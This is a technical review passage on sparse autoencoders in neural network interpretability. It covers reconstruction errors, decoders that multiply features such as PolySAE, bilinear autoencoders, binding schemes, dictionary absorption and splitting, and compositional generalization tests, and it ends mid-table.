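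In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions much more than the random points did. One possible explanation was that SAEs systematically leave out something the network relies on.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap on about two million tokens but questioned the comparison with random directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random directions don't reflect this. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with matching covariance. These changes generally affected the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same size.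 The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result in writing that the effect disappears.

If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features. The reconstruction errors then do roughly as much damage as we would expect from changing ordinary features by the same amount. This removes a reason to suspect that the errors contain something special, but it does not show what they contain.

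Some of the damage may come from the form of the reconstruction rather than from missing information. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) shows that briefly finetuning an SAE reduces the harm to the model's predictions. Passing the unchanged SAE's output through a small linear correction achieved about 60% of the same gain. The correction takes only the reconstruction as input, so it cannot restore lost information and can only put what remains into a form that the network handles better.

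### Nonlinear does not mean relational

A sparse autoencoder's error is nonlinear if a linear map cannot predict it from the activation. This is different from configural computation, whose result cannot be explained by adding up separate contributions from the parts of the input.

In the earlier example, a network has computed r = A AND B and written it along its own direction w, so the activation is x = a u + b v + r w. If the dictionary has latents for u and v but not for w, the reconstruction omits the relation entirely and the error is r w. This error is still a linear function of the activation, because x already contains r along w and a linear map can copy it.

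Conversely, an SAE's reconstruction error can encode a conjunction that the network never computed. Suppose the activation is purely part-based, x = 2a u + b v, and the SAE keeps only its largest latent. It reconstructs either part alone, but when both are present it keeps u and drops v. The error is therefore v when both parts are present and zero otherwise. If the four combinations of parts are equally common, a linear map predicts two thirds of the variance in this error.

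| Case | Relation in the activation | Linear share of error | Nonlinear share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lacks the network's AND feature | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| SAE keeps only its largest latent | No | 67% | 33% |
| One latent has too high a threshold | No | 7% | 93% |

The interaction contrast separates these cases better because it is additive over vectors, so the activation's contrast equals the reconstruction's contrast plus the error's. In the first case, the activation has a contrast of w, all of it in the error. In the second, the activation has a contrast of zero because the reconstruction's contrast of −v cancels the error's contrast of v. An interaction in the error is therefore evidence of a lost relation only if the activation has it too.

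This test needs matched inputs for all four combinations of parts, whereas Engels and colleagues used ordinary text. Predicting the SAE's error from products of its latents would come closer to testing for interactions, but it would also detect interactions that the SAE itself created.

### Searching the error for specific information

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?*, looked for relations directly in the error. They suspected that networks compute many arbitrary combinations of features, each rare and weak enough for an SAE to leave out. Using claims such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine", they trained linear probes for yes-or-no properties, including who made the claim and whether it was true, and for the XOR of each pair of properties.

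The probes read the XORs more accurately from the error than from the reconstruction, but accuracy was also very high on the reconstruction, so the relations were not confined to the error. The individual properties were also easier to read from the error than from the full activation, which made the researchers suspect their training method. When they used a better method on a different set of tasks, probes on the full activation did best and probes on the error no longer had an advantage. They advise scepticism about all results from the first method, including the XOR results.

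Their experiments on grammar make a better case that the errors contain something the network needs. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model must make the next verb agree with the subject, "girls", rather than the nearer noun, "assistants". Kutsyk and colleagues measured how strongly Gemma 2 2B preferred the right verb form, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with all its latents and SAE errors set to their averages. They kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of them. Replacing the SAE errors at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

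Much of the damage therefore arises because later layers fail to compute certain features when the errors are missing. A reader of the post suggested that removing the errors may simply distort the activation so much that later layers malfunction. But transferring the errors from a prompt that called for the other verb form pushed the model towards that form, so the errors must contain some information about the sentence they came from. That information could be just the grammatical number of the subject, which is a property of one part of the sentence. To test whether the errors encode a relation between the nouns, the researchers would need to vary the number of both nouns and compute the contrast.

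Board games offer a stricter check because the full arrangement of the pieces is known. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess moves. Linear probes recovered the state of the board from the transformer's activations with a score of 0.98, while a reconstruction from SAE latents scored 0.85 at best. The SAEs had missed or obscured some of the arrangement, but the experiment did not test whether the unrecovered information was in the SAEs' error or spread over latents that the reconstruction rule did not use.

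### When the error is small

A dictionary of unconnected conjunction features can have no error, and a dictionary can also reconstruct well with the wrong features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data made from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features, and the average share matched was at most 3.6% in any setting. Doubling the training time for one group of 20 SAEs made almost no difference.

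The SAEs in this experiment were barely sparse. They typically had more than 70 latents active at once, counting even tiny activations, and accurate reconstruction is easy with more active latents than dimensions. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap at controlled sparsity, though with less accurate reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on data with 3,200 true features. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three features.

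The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study that split a language model's representations of concepts into a component chosen for its influence on the model's words and a remainder. The influential component typically made up 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. An SAE could miss the influential component and still have a low error, although the study did not test whether SAEs do. Conversely, one SAE used 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token.

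Relations can also be present in the reconstruction without being in any single latent. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations by combining latents. Moving a real activation a short distance hardly changes GPT-2's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stability. Accounting for the latents' statistics and the angles between their directions made the artificial activations more like real ones, but still not stable in this way. The researchers conclude that "bags of SAE latents" cannot explain real activations. Some of the missing structure may therefore lie in which latents occur together and how strongly. Describing each latent on its own leaves out this information, even when the reconstruction is perfect.

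## Decoders that multiply features

If part of an activation's structure lies in which latents occur together, a decoder could capture it by multiplying latents as well as adding them. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "Starbucks". Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "star" and one for "coffee". When both are active, an ordinary decoder adds the "star" and "coffee" directions, whether the text names the brand or the two words just occur together. To distinguish these cases, it needs a separate "Starbucks" latent, a conjunction feature with no link to "star" or "coffee".

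When two latents are both active, a decoder with a product term can add another direction specific to that pair. The conjunction still depends on its parts, so weakening the "star" latent also weakens the conjunction.

The product only partly solves the Starbucks problem, though. A decoder's only input is the latents' values. If "star" and "coffee" have the same values on the brand name as on a word in a story about a film star drinking coffee, any decoder will reconstruct both words identically. PolySAE can safely add a brand direction only if the two latents are rarely strong on the same token for other reasons.

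### From a sum to a polynomial

PolySAE keeps the encoder of an ordinary SAE and adds two terms to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢ zⱼ bᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢ zⱼ zₖ gᵢⱼₖ

Here aᵢ is the direction for a single latent, bᵢⱼ the direction for a pair and gᵢⱼₖ the direction for a triple. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, which control the strength of the products. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

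Storing a direction for every pair would be impractical. The 16,384 latents in these experiments form about 134 million pairs, and each direction in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, for a total of about 103 billion numbers. PolySAE computes the pair directions from shared factors. In GPT-2 small, each latent has a list of 64 weights. The decoder multiplies each active latent's list by the latent's value and adds the lists entry by entry, which gives 64 totals. It squares each total and multiplies the result by an output direction. Squaring a sum produces the products of all its terms, as in (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q², so the 64 squares contain terms for every pair of active latents. Cubing the totals does the same for triples.

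In a small example with only one total, let "star" and "coffee" each have the value 1 when active and add 0.5 to the total. Their own directions are s and c, the output direction is w, λ₂ is 1, and there is no term for triples.

| Active latents | Total | Squared total | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Star" | 0.5 | 0.25 | s + 0.25w |
| "Coffee" | 0.5 | 0.25 | c + 0.25w |
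| Both | 1 | 1 | s + c + w |

Activating "star" adds s + 0.25w when "coffee" is inactive and s + 0.75w when it is active. The interaction contrast is the difference, 0.5w. In an ordinary SAE, "star" would add the same vector in both cases.

Sharing the factors puts all 134 million pair directions in the same 64-dimensional space, so most pairs cannot have a direction of their own. Koromilas and colleagues cite tensor-product binding, Smolensky's 1990 scheme for attaching parts to roles, as an inspiration. But their products are the same in either order, so multiplying "dog" by "man" does not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

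### Better probes with similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. They then tested single latents on six text classification tasks, such as identifying a language, a profession or the topic of a news story. For each label, they chose the latent whose average value differed most between texts with and without the label. They measured its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The table averages the results over the three sparsity methods.

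| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2% | 77.9% | 11.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 66.8% | 76.3% | 9.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5% | 67.8% | 3.3 |

PolySAE's average gain over the ordinary SAE is about 8 points when the classifier uses one latent, and the gain is smallest for the largest model. With five latents, the average gain falls to about 5.5 points, calculated by adding the reported improvements to the single-latent scores. On Gemma with the TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, the ordinary SAE leads by 84.6% to 77.6% when the classifier uses five latents. Part of PolySAE's advantage therefore comes from concentrating information in fewer latents.

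These classifiers use the latents' values but not their products, so the product terms can help only by changing what the encoder learns. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products account for variation due to context, which lets each latent keep a more focused meaning.

That is plausible, but the products did not make reconstruction more accurate. PolySAE's error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three, and the same in two at the reported precision. With ideal training, PolySAE could not do worse on its training data, since training could set λ₂ and λ₃ to zero. The small increases probably come from imperfect training. But if activations contained much pairwise structure that an ordinary SAE misses, the error should have fallen.

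Koromilas and colleagues also tested PolySAE on GPT-2 small with parts of its design removed. Without a limit on the number of factors, the F1 score was 76.0%. Limiting them cut the parameters from 37.7 million to 13.3 million and lowered the score to 75.0%. Requiring the factors to be perpendicular raised the score to 77.9% without adding parameters. The comparison doesn't include a version without products that builds its linear term the same way. Since the perpendicular factors alone add 2.9 points, some of the remaining gain over an ordinary SAE might also come from how PolySAE builds its linear term.

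Extra capacity is a less likely explanation. PolySAE adds about 690,000 parameters to an SAE with 25 million, and the product terms account for fewer than 100,000 of them. Adding 690,000 parameters to an ordinary SAE would give it only about 450 more latents. Training took 20% longer and used 10% more GPU memory.

The benchmark is a weak test of whether latents match the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values during training. In one setting, the best single latents of these SAEs classified text with 0.70 accuracy, the same as those of a fully trained SAE. Across all settings, freezing parts of an SAE lowered accuracy by at most 0.07. PolySAE's gains on the three smaller models are larger than that, so they are probably not just luck, but latents can evidently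 do well on such tasks without being the directions that the network uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that improved conventional classifiers matched those built on SAE latents.

### What the pair weights show

For each pair of latents in GPT-2 small, Koromilas and colleagues compared the strength of the pair's product term with how often the two latents were active on the same token. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, they found a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence and the latents' covariance. They conclude that PolySAE's interactions reflect composition more than frequency.

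The two correlations measure different things. Covariance is the average product of two latents minus the product of their averages, so it rises almost automatically when they are active together more often. The strength of a product term is a fixed weight that does not depend on how often the decoder uses it. The low correlation shows that the weights are not simply a table of word-pair frequencies, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero with co-occurrence, so it is not evidence that the weights represent meaningful combinations.

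Strong weights on pairs of features that rarely occur together need particular caution. Koromilas and colleagues single out these pairs as likely compositions, but all pairs share the same 64 factors, so even a pair that never occurs has a weight. Training cannot correct that weight directly, because the product of the two features is always zero.

To estimate how many interactions are meaningful, they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 of the 292,361 latent pairs with a non-negligible weight. It scored 8,550 pairs (12%) above 0.9 for how well example sentences matched the combined concept. But both latents were active in those sentences, so the sentences might match the combined concept just as well for pairs with no product term. Rating such pairs would provide a baseline. The hand-picked examples are also open to interpretation. On "Starbucks", for instance, the ordinary SAE activated a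 latent whose typical tokens are "Apple" and "Google", which seems a reasonable way to represent a company name.

### Steering without the product

Koromilas and colleagues next tested whether the directions can steer GPT-2 small towards a combined concept. They chose 27 pairs of latents, such as "Canada" and "oil", and gave each pair a target word and 12 neutral prompts. While the model generated text, they added the two latents' directions to its activations at every token.

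Steering with PolySAE's directions raised the target word's rank among the model's next-token predictions in 230 of 324 cases and lowered it in three. PolySAE's directions did better than the ordinary SAE's, on average across prompts, for 21 of the 27 concepts. For instance, on a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, steering with PolySAE produced "Keystone XL" and steering with the ordinary SAE produced "Trans Mountain pipeline". Without steering, the output was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

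They added aᵢ + aⱼ, the sum of the two single-latent directions, without the pair direction bᵢⱼ, so the experiment did not test the learned interaction. If anything, it shows that a plain sum of two parts is often enough to produce the combined concept. The concepts also came from PolySAE's own list of interesting interactions, which favours PolySAE. A direct test would add bᵢⱼ by itself and compare the effect with that of adding the pair direction of two unrelated latents.

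### Predicting the error from pairs of latents

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, began with the reconstruction error instead. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. This second model is a neural factorization machine, which has a linear part and a part that multiplies pairs. Each latent has a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers, and the product part starts from

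½ [(Σ zᵢ vᵢ)² − Σ (zᵢ vᵢ)²]

with the squares taken separately for each of the 300 numbers. Subtracting the individual squares leaves only products of different latents. With the weights of 0.5 from the Starbucks example, the result is 0.25 when both latents are active and zero otherwise.

The correction reduced the error by about 23% on new text. The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction by size, and the product part made up 4.5%. Claflin suggests that the linear part captures combinations that a much larger SAE might learn, while the product part captures combinations that no ordinary SAE can.

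The linear part may simply be correcting the SAE's decoder directions. If it adds Σ zᵢ wᵢ to the SAE's output, Σ zᵢ dᵢ, the result is Σ zᵢ (dᵢ + wᵢ), which is an ordinary decoder with different directions. As long as both parts receive the same latent values, fitting the original decoder better could achieve the same correction without a larger dictionary or interactions. There was probably room for improvement because the comparison used only the 250 most active latents per token.

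Claflin then trained the SAE and the factorization machine together, with 1,024 active latents per token. The error fell from 0.275 for an ordinary SAE to 0.162, which Claflin reports as a 41.3% improvement. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also changed its predictions less:

| Added component | Reduction in the change to predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear part alone | 50.9% |
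| Product part alone | 8.6% |
| Both | 51.9% |

The product part has only about 3% of the parameters, so 8.6% is high for its size. But adding the products to the linear part gains only one percentage point.

Capacity is a serious concern here because the added components make up about a third of the combined model's 496 million parameters. The linear part computes nothing that the SAE's own decoder could not, so it may have helped mainly by making training easier. Claflin trained on 5 million tokens, while Koromilas and colleagues used 300 to 500 million for smaller dictionaries. An ordinary SAE with as many parameters as the combined model, trained for longer, would be a fairer comparison.

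Claflin also found that the jointly trained latents fell into two groups, and that those with small weights in the SAE contributed relatively more to the added components. Claflin therefore proposes that networks encode feature identity and feature integration separately. But a latent with a small weight in one component will tend to have a larger share of its total weight in the others. The division of weight between the SAE's decoder and the linear part is also arbitrary, because moving weight between them leaves the output unchanged.

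### Formality and emotion in a two-by-two design

To see whether the product part affects the model's behaviour, Claflin trained another SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the factorization machine's internal activity. The test texts were formal or informal, and emotional or neutral. Latent 4022 differed most across the four kinds of text, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is still convincing after correcting for the search through 7,500 latents.

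Claflin then fixed this latent at several values and measured how the logits changed for four sets of words: formal and neutral ("therefore"), formal and emotional ("devastated"), casual and neutral ("yeah"), and casual and emotional ("totally"). The changes showed an interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Changing the linear weights produced no such interaction, and neither did fixing a latent that had not responded to the texts.

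Claflin's analysis measures an interaction between two properties of the words whose logits are measured, formality and emotion, rather than between two features inside the model. Claflin manipulates only one latent, and adding a single fixed direction to an activation can raise the logit of "totally" without raising those of the other words. If the logits of the four word sets change by 0, 0, 0 and 1, the contrast is 1, even though the experimenter has not combined two features. To test for an interaction between features, Claflin would have to turn an emotion latent and a formality latent on and off independently, and measure the same words in all four conditions.

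The result is also fragile, because the interaction was about as significant with latent 4022 set to zero (p = 0.026) as with it set to −4 or 4 times its value (p = 0.027 and 0.040). Claflin could not determine what such latents represent, since the tokens that activated them most were mainly closing brackets and words like "that".

### Multiplying inside the encoder

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the multiplication in the encoder. Each latent of a bilinear autoencoder is the product of two linear readings of the activation:

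z = (l · x)(r · x)

The autoencoder then reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates in x, written xxᵀ, instead of x itself. For example, the activation (3, −2) becomes the four numbers 9, −6, −6 and 4. The activation (−3, 2) gives the same four numbers, so the method loses the activation's overall sign.

| Method | What it multiplies | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| PolySAE | Sparse latents | The activation |
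| Claflin's factorization machine | Sparse latents | The SAE's error |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Linear readings of the activation | Products of the activation's coordinates |

Bilinear autoencoders are meant to find curved shapes in activation space, such as a circle of years, which an ordinary SAE may split among many latents. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained several versions on a small Qwen 3.5 model. Latents that combined several squared readings reconstructed better than latents limited to one, and unrestricted latents did better still. One latent distinguished uses of "in" by whether a time or a place came next. Dooms and Gauderis warn that it is difficult to compare these autoencoders' reconstruction with that of ordinary SAEs because the targets differ.

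Using products of activations as the target also introduces interactions. Even for the part-based activation x = a u + b v, the products include the term ab(uvᵀ + vuᵀ), which is nonzero only when both parts are present. A latent that reads u and v will therefore compute an AND, even if the network never did. Such a latent can still usefully describe how activations are distributed.

The individual latents are not stable either. Dooms and colleagues found that 15% to 50% of individual latents matched between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, although the overall subspaces matched by more than 90% when sparsity was similar. If different products describe the same activations about equally well, we cannot tell from good reconstruction which ones the network computed. Both papers leave interventions on the latents to future work.

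### Products in the decoder and products in the network

A product term can improve the reconstruction of an activation even when the network has not combined the features. Suppose x = a u + b v, where a and b are each 0 or 1, and u and v are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The encoder projects x onto each direction and subtracts 0.5, so that neither latent is active when only the other feature is present. The decoder's directions are 2u and 2v.

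| Parts present | Activation | Latent values | Linear reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | u | 0.5, 0 | u |
| B | v | 0, 0.5 | v |
| Both | u + v | 1, 1 | 2u + 2v |

The linear decoder reconstructs three of the four cases correctly but returns twice the correct vector when both parts are present, because the overlap inflates both latents. Adding the product term −(u + v)zₐz_b makes all four reconstructions exact. The activation's interaction contrast is zero, so the product term corrects the encoder's distortion. Better reading directions would avoid the problem in this small example, but a large dictionary cannot avoid every overlap.

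Computing the contrast on the raw activations would expose this error. A nonzero contrast would show that the activation itself contains an interaction, but not that the network multiplied anything. When a and b are 0 or 1, the product ab and the threshold function ReLU(a + b − 1) are equal. They can differ when the features take other values. If both features equal 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the threshold function gives 0. If both equal 2, the results are 4 and 3. Inputs that vary the features' strength could therefore help distinguish multiplication from a threshold, whereas a decoder that can only multiply will approximate either one with products.

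A polynomial decoder may also describe an activation with features that the network didn't use to compute it. PolySAE describes the activation on "Starbucks" with the latents for "star" and "coffee", but the network could have learned the brand as a familiar word and retrieved its meaning directly. "Star" and "coffee" would then only be associations of the brand. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) notes that work on polynomial SAEs has not tested whether latents combine in the model's later behaviour. To test where the brand direction comes from, researchers would have to intervene in an earlier layer, on whatever represents "star" or "coffee" there. If the brand direction remains when either one is removed, the network did not need to combine them.

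## Binding parts to roles and recognising new combinations

A picture of a blue square and a red circle has the same colours and shapes as a picture of a red square and a blue circle. If a network represented each picture by adding up its directions for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", the two sums would be identical, and no later layer could tell the pictures apart. The network needs binding, which means recording which part goes with which role, place or object. Multiplying latents, as PolySAE does, would not help, because the latents for all four features are active for both pictures.

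In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) survey proposed binding schemes and ask how each would affect a feature dictionary.

### Ways to record a role

The simplest scheme gives each role its own matrix. Let A stand for the first object and B for the second. The network stores the first picture as

A(blue + square) + B(red + circle)

and the second as A(red + square) + B(blue + circle). If A and B are random rotations, "blue" rotated by A is nearly perpendicular to "blue" rotated by B. A later layer can then check whether the first object is blue by comparing the stored vector with A·blue. The price is more interference, because the space now has to hold two directions for every property. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention layers do something similar when they pass information between tokens through fixed matrices.

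Role matrices record order without any interaction. In the general form Ax + By, replacing x has the same effect whatever y is, so the interaction contrast between the two roles is zero. The visual anagram classifier that scored each piece at each place separately worked the same way.

Smolensky's tensor products do involve an interaction. They bind x to y by multiplying every entry of x by every entry of y, which gives a table of numbers written xyᵀ. The first picture becomes blue·squareᵀ + red·circleᵀ. Multiplying this table by "square" returns "blue" if the shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If x′ and y′ are alternative fillers for the two roles, the interaction contrast is (x − x′)(y − y′)ᵀ, which is zero only if one of the fillers stays the same. The drawback is that two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a table of a million. Later variants compress the table and recover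 the parts approximately. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, the evidence that trained networks use such products is mixed, with largely negative results for CLIP and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

A network could also mark two tokens as belonging together by giving them matching tags, much as a database links records through a shared identifier. Feng and Steinhardt found signs of this in language models. The tags lie in a small subspace, and two tokens count as bound if their tags are close. The tags could be practically random and differ from one text to the next, in which case an SAE would have no recurring direction to learn. An SAE also encodes each token's vector separately, whereas the relation is a similarity between two vectors.

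### One property under several entries

Suppose a network has m features and stores a pair (x, y) as x + Ay. An SAE trained on these vectors will probably find 2m directions, because "blue" and A·blue look like two different features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. If the network uses tensor products instead, the SAE can find up to m² directions, one for each combination.

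| Scheme | Stored vector | Interaction contrast | Dictionary entries for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | x + y | Zero | 1,000 |
| Role matrix | x + Ay | Zero | 2,000 |
| Tensor product | Compressed xyᵀ | Usually nonzero | Up to 1,000,000 |

A dictionary with echo features still represents the binding, because the latent for A·blue is active only when the object in that role is blue. But the list of latents does not show that A·blue and plain "blue" concern the same colour, or that A·blue and A·square concern the same object. Someone who knew the matrix A could reconnect them. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for role matrices and would help organise the dictionary.

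Echo features could also mislead anyone trying to control a model. If a layer adds information about the previous token, each token's vector becomes tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁. A probe for toxic text, trained only on harmless final words, would then learn the direction A·toxic. The probe might predict toxicity well, but removing that direction would leave the current word's "toxic" direction intact, and that direction may matter more for what the model writes next.

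Rare combinations are another problem for tensor products. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an SAE to learn, while "inspiring architecture" is not. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, but they mention a 2023 language model dictionary that fits the pattern. It had no general latent for English prepositions, but had one for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

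### When sparsity favours "blue square"

Such latents need not reflect how the network binds anything. In the part-based example with perpendicular unit vectors, a single latent for two parts together had a sparsity penalty of √2, compared with 2 for separate latents. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this lower penalty determines what SAEs learn in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*.

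The data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes. Every input combined one feature from each set. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the compressed vectors mostly learned the diagonals, one for each combination of colour and shape. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty did not reliably prevent this. An extra penalty on overlapping latents did not reliably prevent it either, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four original directions.

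Whether this counts as an error depends on the data. In one version, the colour and the shape always had equal strength, so every input lay exactly on a diagonal. Anders and colleagues concede that pairs are arguably the natural description of such data. In another version, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. This happened because the penalty is lower for the pairs. With perfect reconstruction, it averages about 0.94 for the pairs and 1 for the original features.

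When 75% of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, more SAEs found the original features, but some still learned pairs. By the same calculation, the objective now favours the original features, with an average penalty of about 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. The remaining pairs therefore probably arose because training settled on a poor solution.

Two sets of two features is also a special case, because it has as many pairs as features, four of each. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes would make 10,000 pairs from 200 features, and each pair would be rare. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to return to learning the original features in such data.

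### Why an optimal dictionary splits hierarchies

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives properties that a dictionary must have at an optimum of the classic objective, without assuming anything about how the data arose. One such property is that no latent is active only when another latent is active.

In Dorrell's example of "labrador" and "dog", the same saving is available if the "labrador" latent points along the sum of the two directions and the "dog" latent switches off for labradors. Because "labrador" never occurs without "dog", the merged latent never needs the correction that such cases would require.

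After the change, the "dog" latent means "dog, but not a labrador". Researchers call this absorption. In a wider dictionary, every breed may get its own latent and the "dog" latent may disappear, which they call splitting. Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with one leftover category.

The same reasoning applies to conjunction features, since "blue square" is active only when "blue" is. Suppose a network writes "blue", "square" and their conjunction along three perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with those three latents is the clearest description of what the network did, but its sparsity penalty on a blue square is 3. A single latent along the sum has a penalty of √3, about 1.73. Training on the classic objective therefore tends to produce a "blue square" latent and a "blue" latent that is inactive on blue squares. The dictionary still records the relation, but the objective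 has removed its link to the parts.

With unlimited latents, the process continues until each input has a latent in its direction, because two latents that point in different directions always incur a larger penalty than one aimed at their sum. Dorrell also checked the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule on the kind of web text used to train the SAE, but some did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. A dictionary without nested latents is thus poor evidence that the network has no hierarchies. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they describe ideal dictionary learning without the limits of a real encoder.

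Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person needs to describe a tree standing alone, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". If the parts occur separately often enough, separate words are more efficient. Peng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. They extend the result to hierarchies and predict that parent features lost to splitting will return as the dictionary grows.

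They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. The best latent for texts beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved. The largest SAE for one of the models contained 114,762 parent-child pairs, including "food" and "potatoes".

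These nested pairs are consistent with Dorrell's proof because the two kinds of SAE enforce sparsity differently. Dorrell's objective penalises the summed size of the latents. Peng and colleagues' SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents, so activating "food" as well as "potatoes" adds no penalty until that limit is reached. When they raised the smaller SAEs' limit to match that of the largest SAEs, the temporary loss of the "a" latent disappeared. Splitting may therefore be largely a result of allowing too few active latents. However, their theory assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed features, so a relation appears in the dictionary only if the model represents it with its own direction.

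### Choosing latents one at a time

Another approach changes the encoder. A standard SAE computes all its latents at once, so two latents with overlapping directions can both fire for the same part of the activation. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm, selects directions one at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around this procedure in *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

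Suppose an activation is 3p + 2q, where p and q are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Projecting it onto each direction separately gives 4 for p and 3.5 for q, which counts the overlap twice. Matching pursuit also starts with 4 for p, but then subtracts 4p and finds 1.5 for q. This is closer to the true values of 3 and 2, but still wrong because the algorithm does not revise its first coefficient.

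Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs merged children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to preserve hierarchies, kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of structure as long as siblings did not overlap too much. On four vision models, it also explained more variance with the same number of active latents. Costa and colleagues warn that it may suit flat or categorical data less well.

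No single encoder is best for every model. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compared a one-step encoder with matching pursuit and with an encoder that repeatedly revises all its latents together. On CLIP, the one-step encoder explained 70.0% of the variance, matching pursuit 76.2% and the repeated-revision encoder 75.8%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit did less than half as much harm to the model's predictions as the one-step encoder, while the repeated-revision encoder did more. All three add up their chosen latents, so a better encoder can pick the right dictionary entries but cannot supply a missing relation.

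### Training on some pairs and testing on others

If a dictionary has learned "blue" and "square" separately, it should handle a blue square even if none appeared in training. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew.

A simplified version of the design has three concepts, "dog", "beach" and "snow". The training data contain dogs on beaches and beaches in snow, while the test data contain dogs in snow. A classifier must say whether "dog" is strongly present. Because dogs always come with beaches during training, a latent that mixes the two works just as well there as one that represents only "dog". The full experiments used 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active at a time. One concept appeared with only half of the others in training and with only the other half in the test. Every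 activation was a weighted sum of the active concepts' directions and had fewer dimensions than there were concepts.

SAEs recovered the concepts poorly. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced one component at a time. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that runs a new search for each input to find a good sparse combination of dictionary directions. They replaced the SAE's dictionary with either the true directions or a dictionary learned by DL-FISTA, which alternates between running FISTA and improving the directions. The table gives the approximate correlation between the recovered values and the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

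| Method of choosing latents | SAE's dictionary | Dictionary from DL-FISTA | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 | | |
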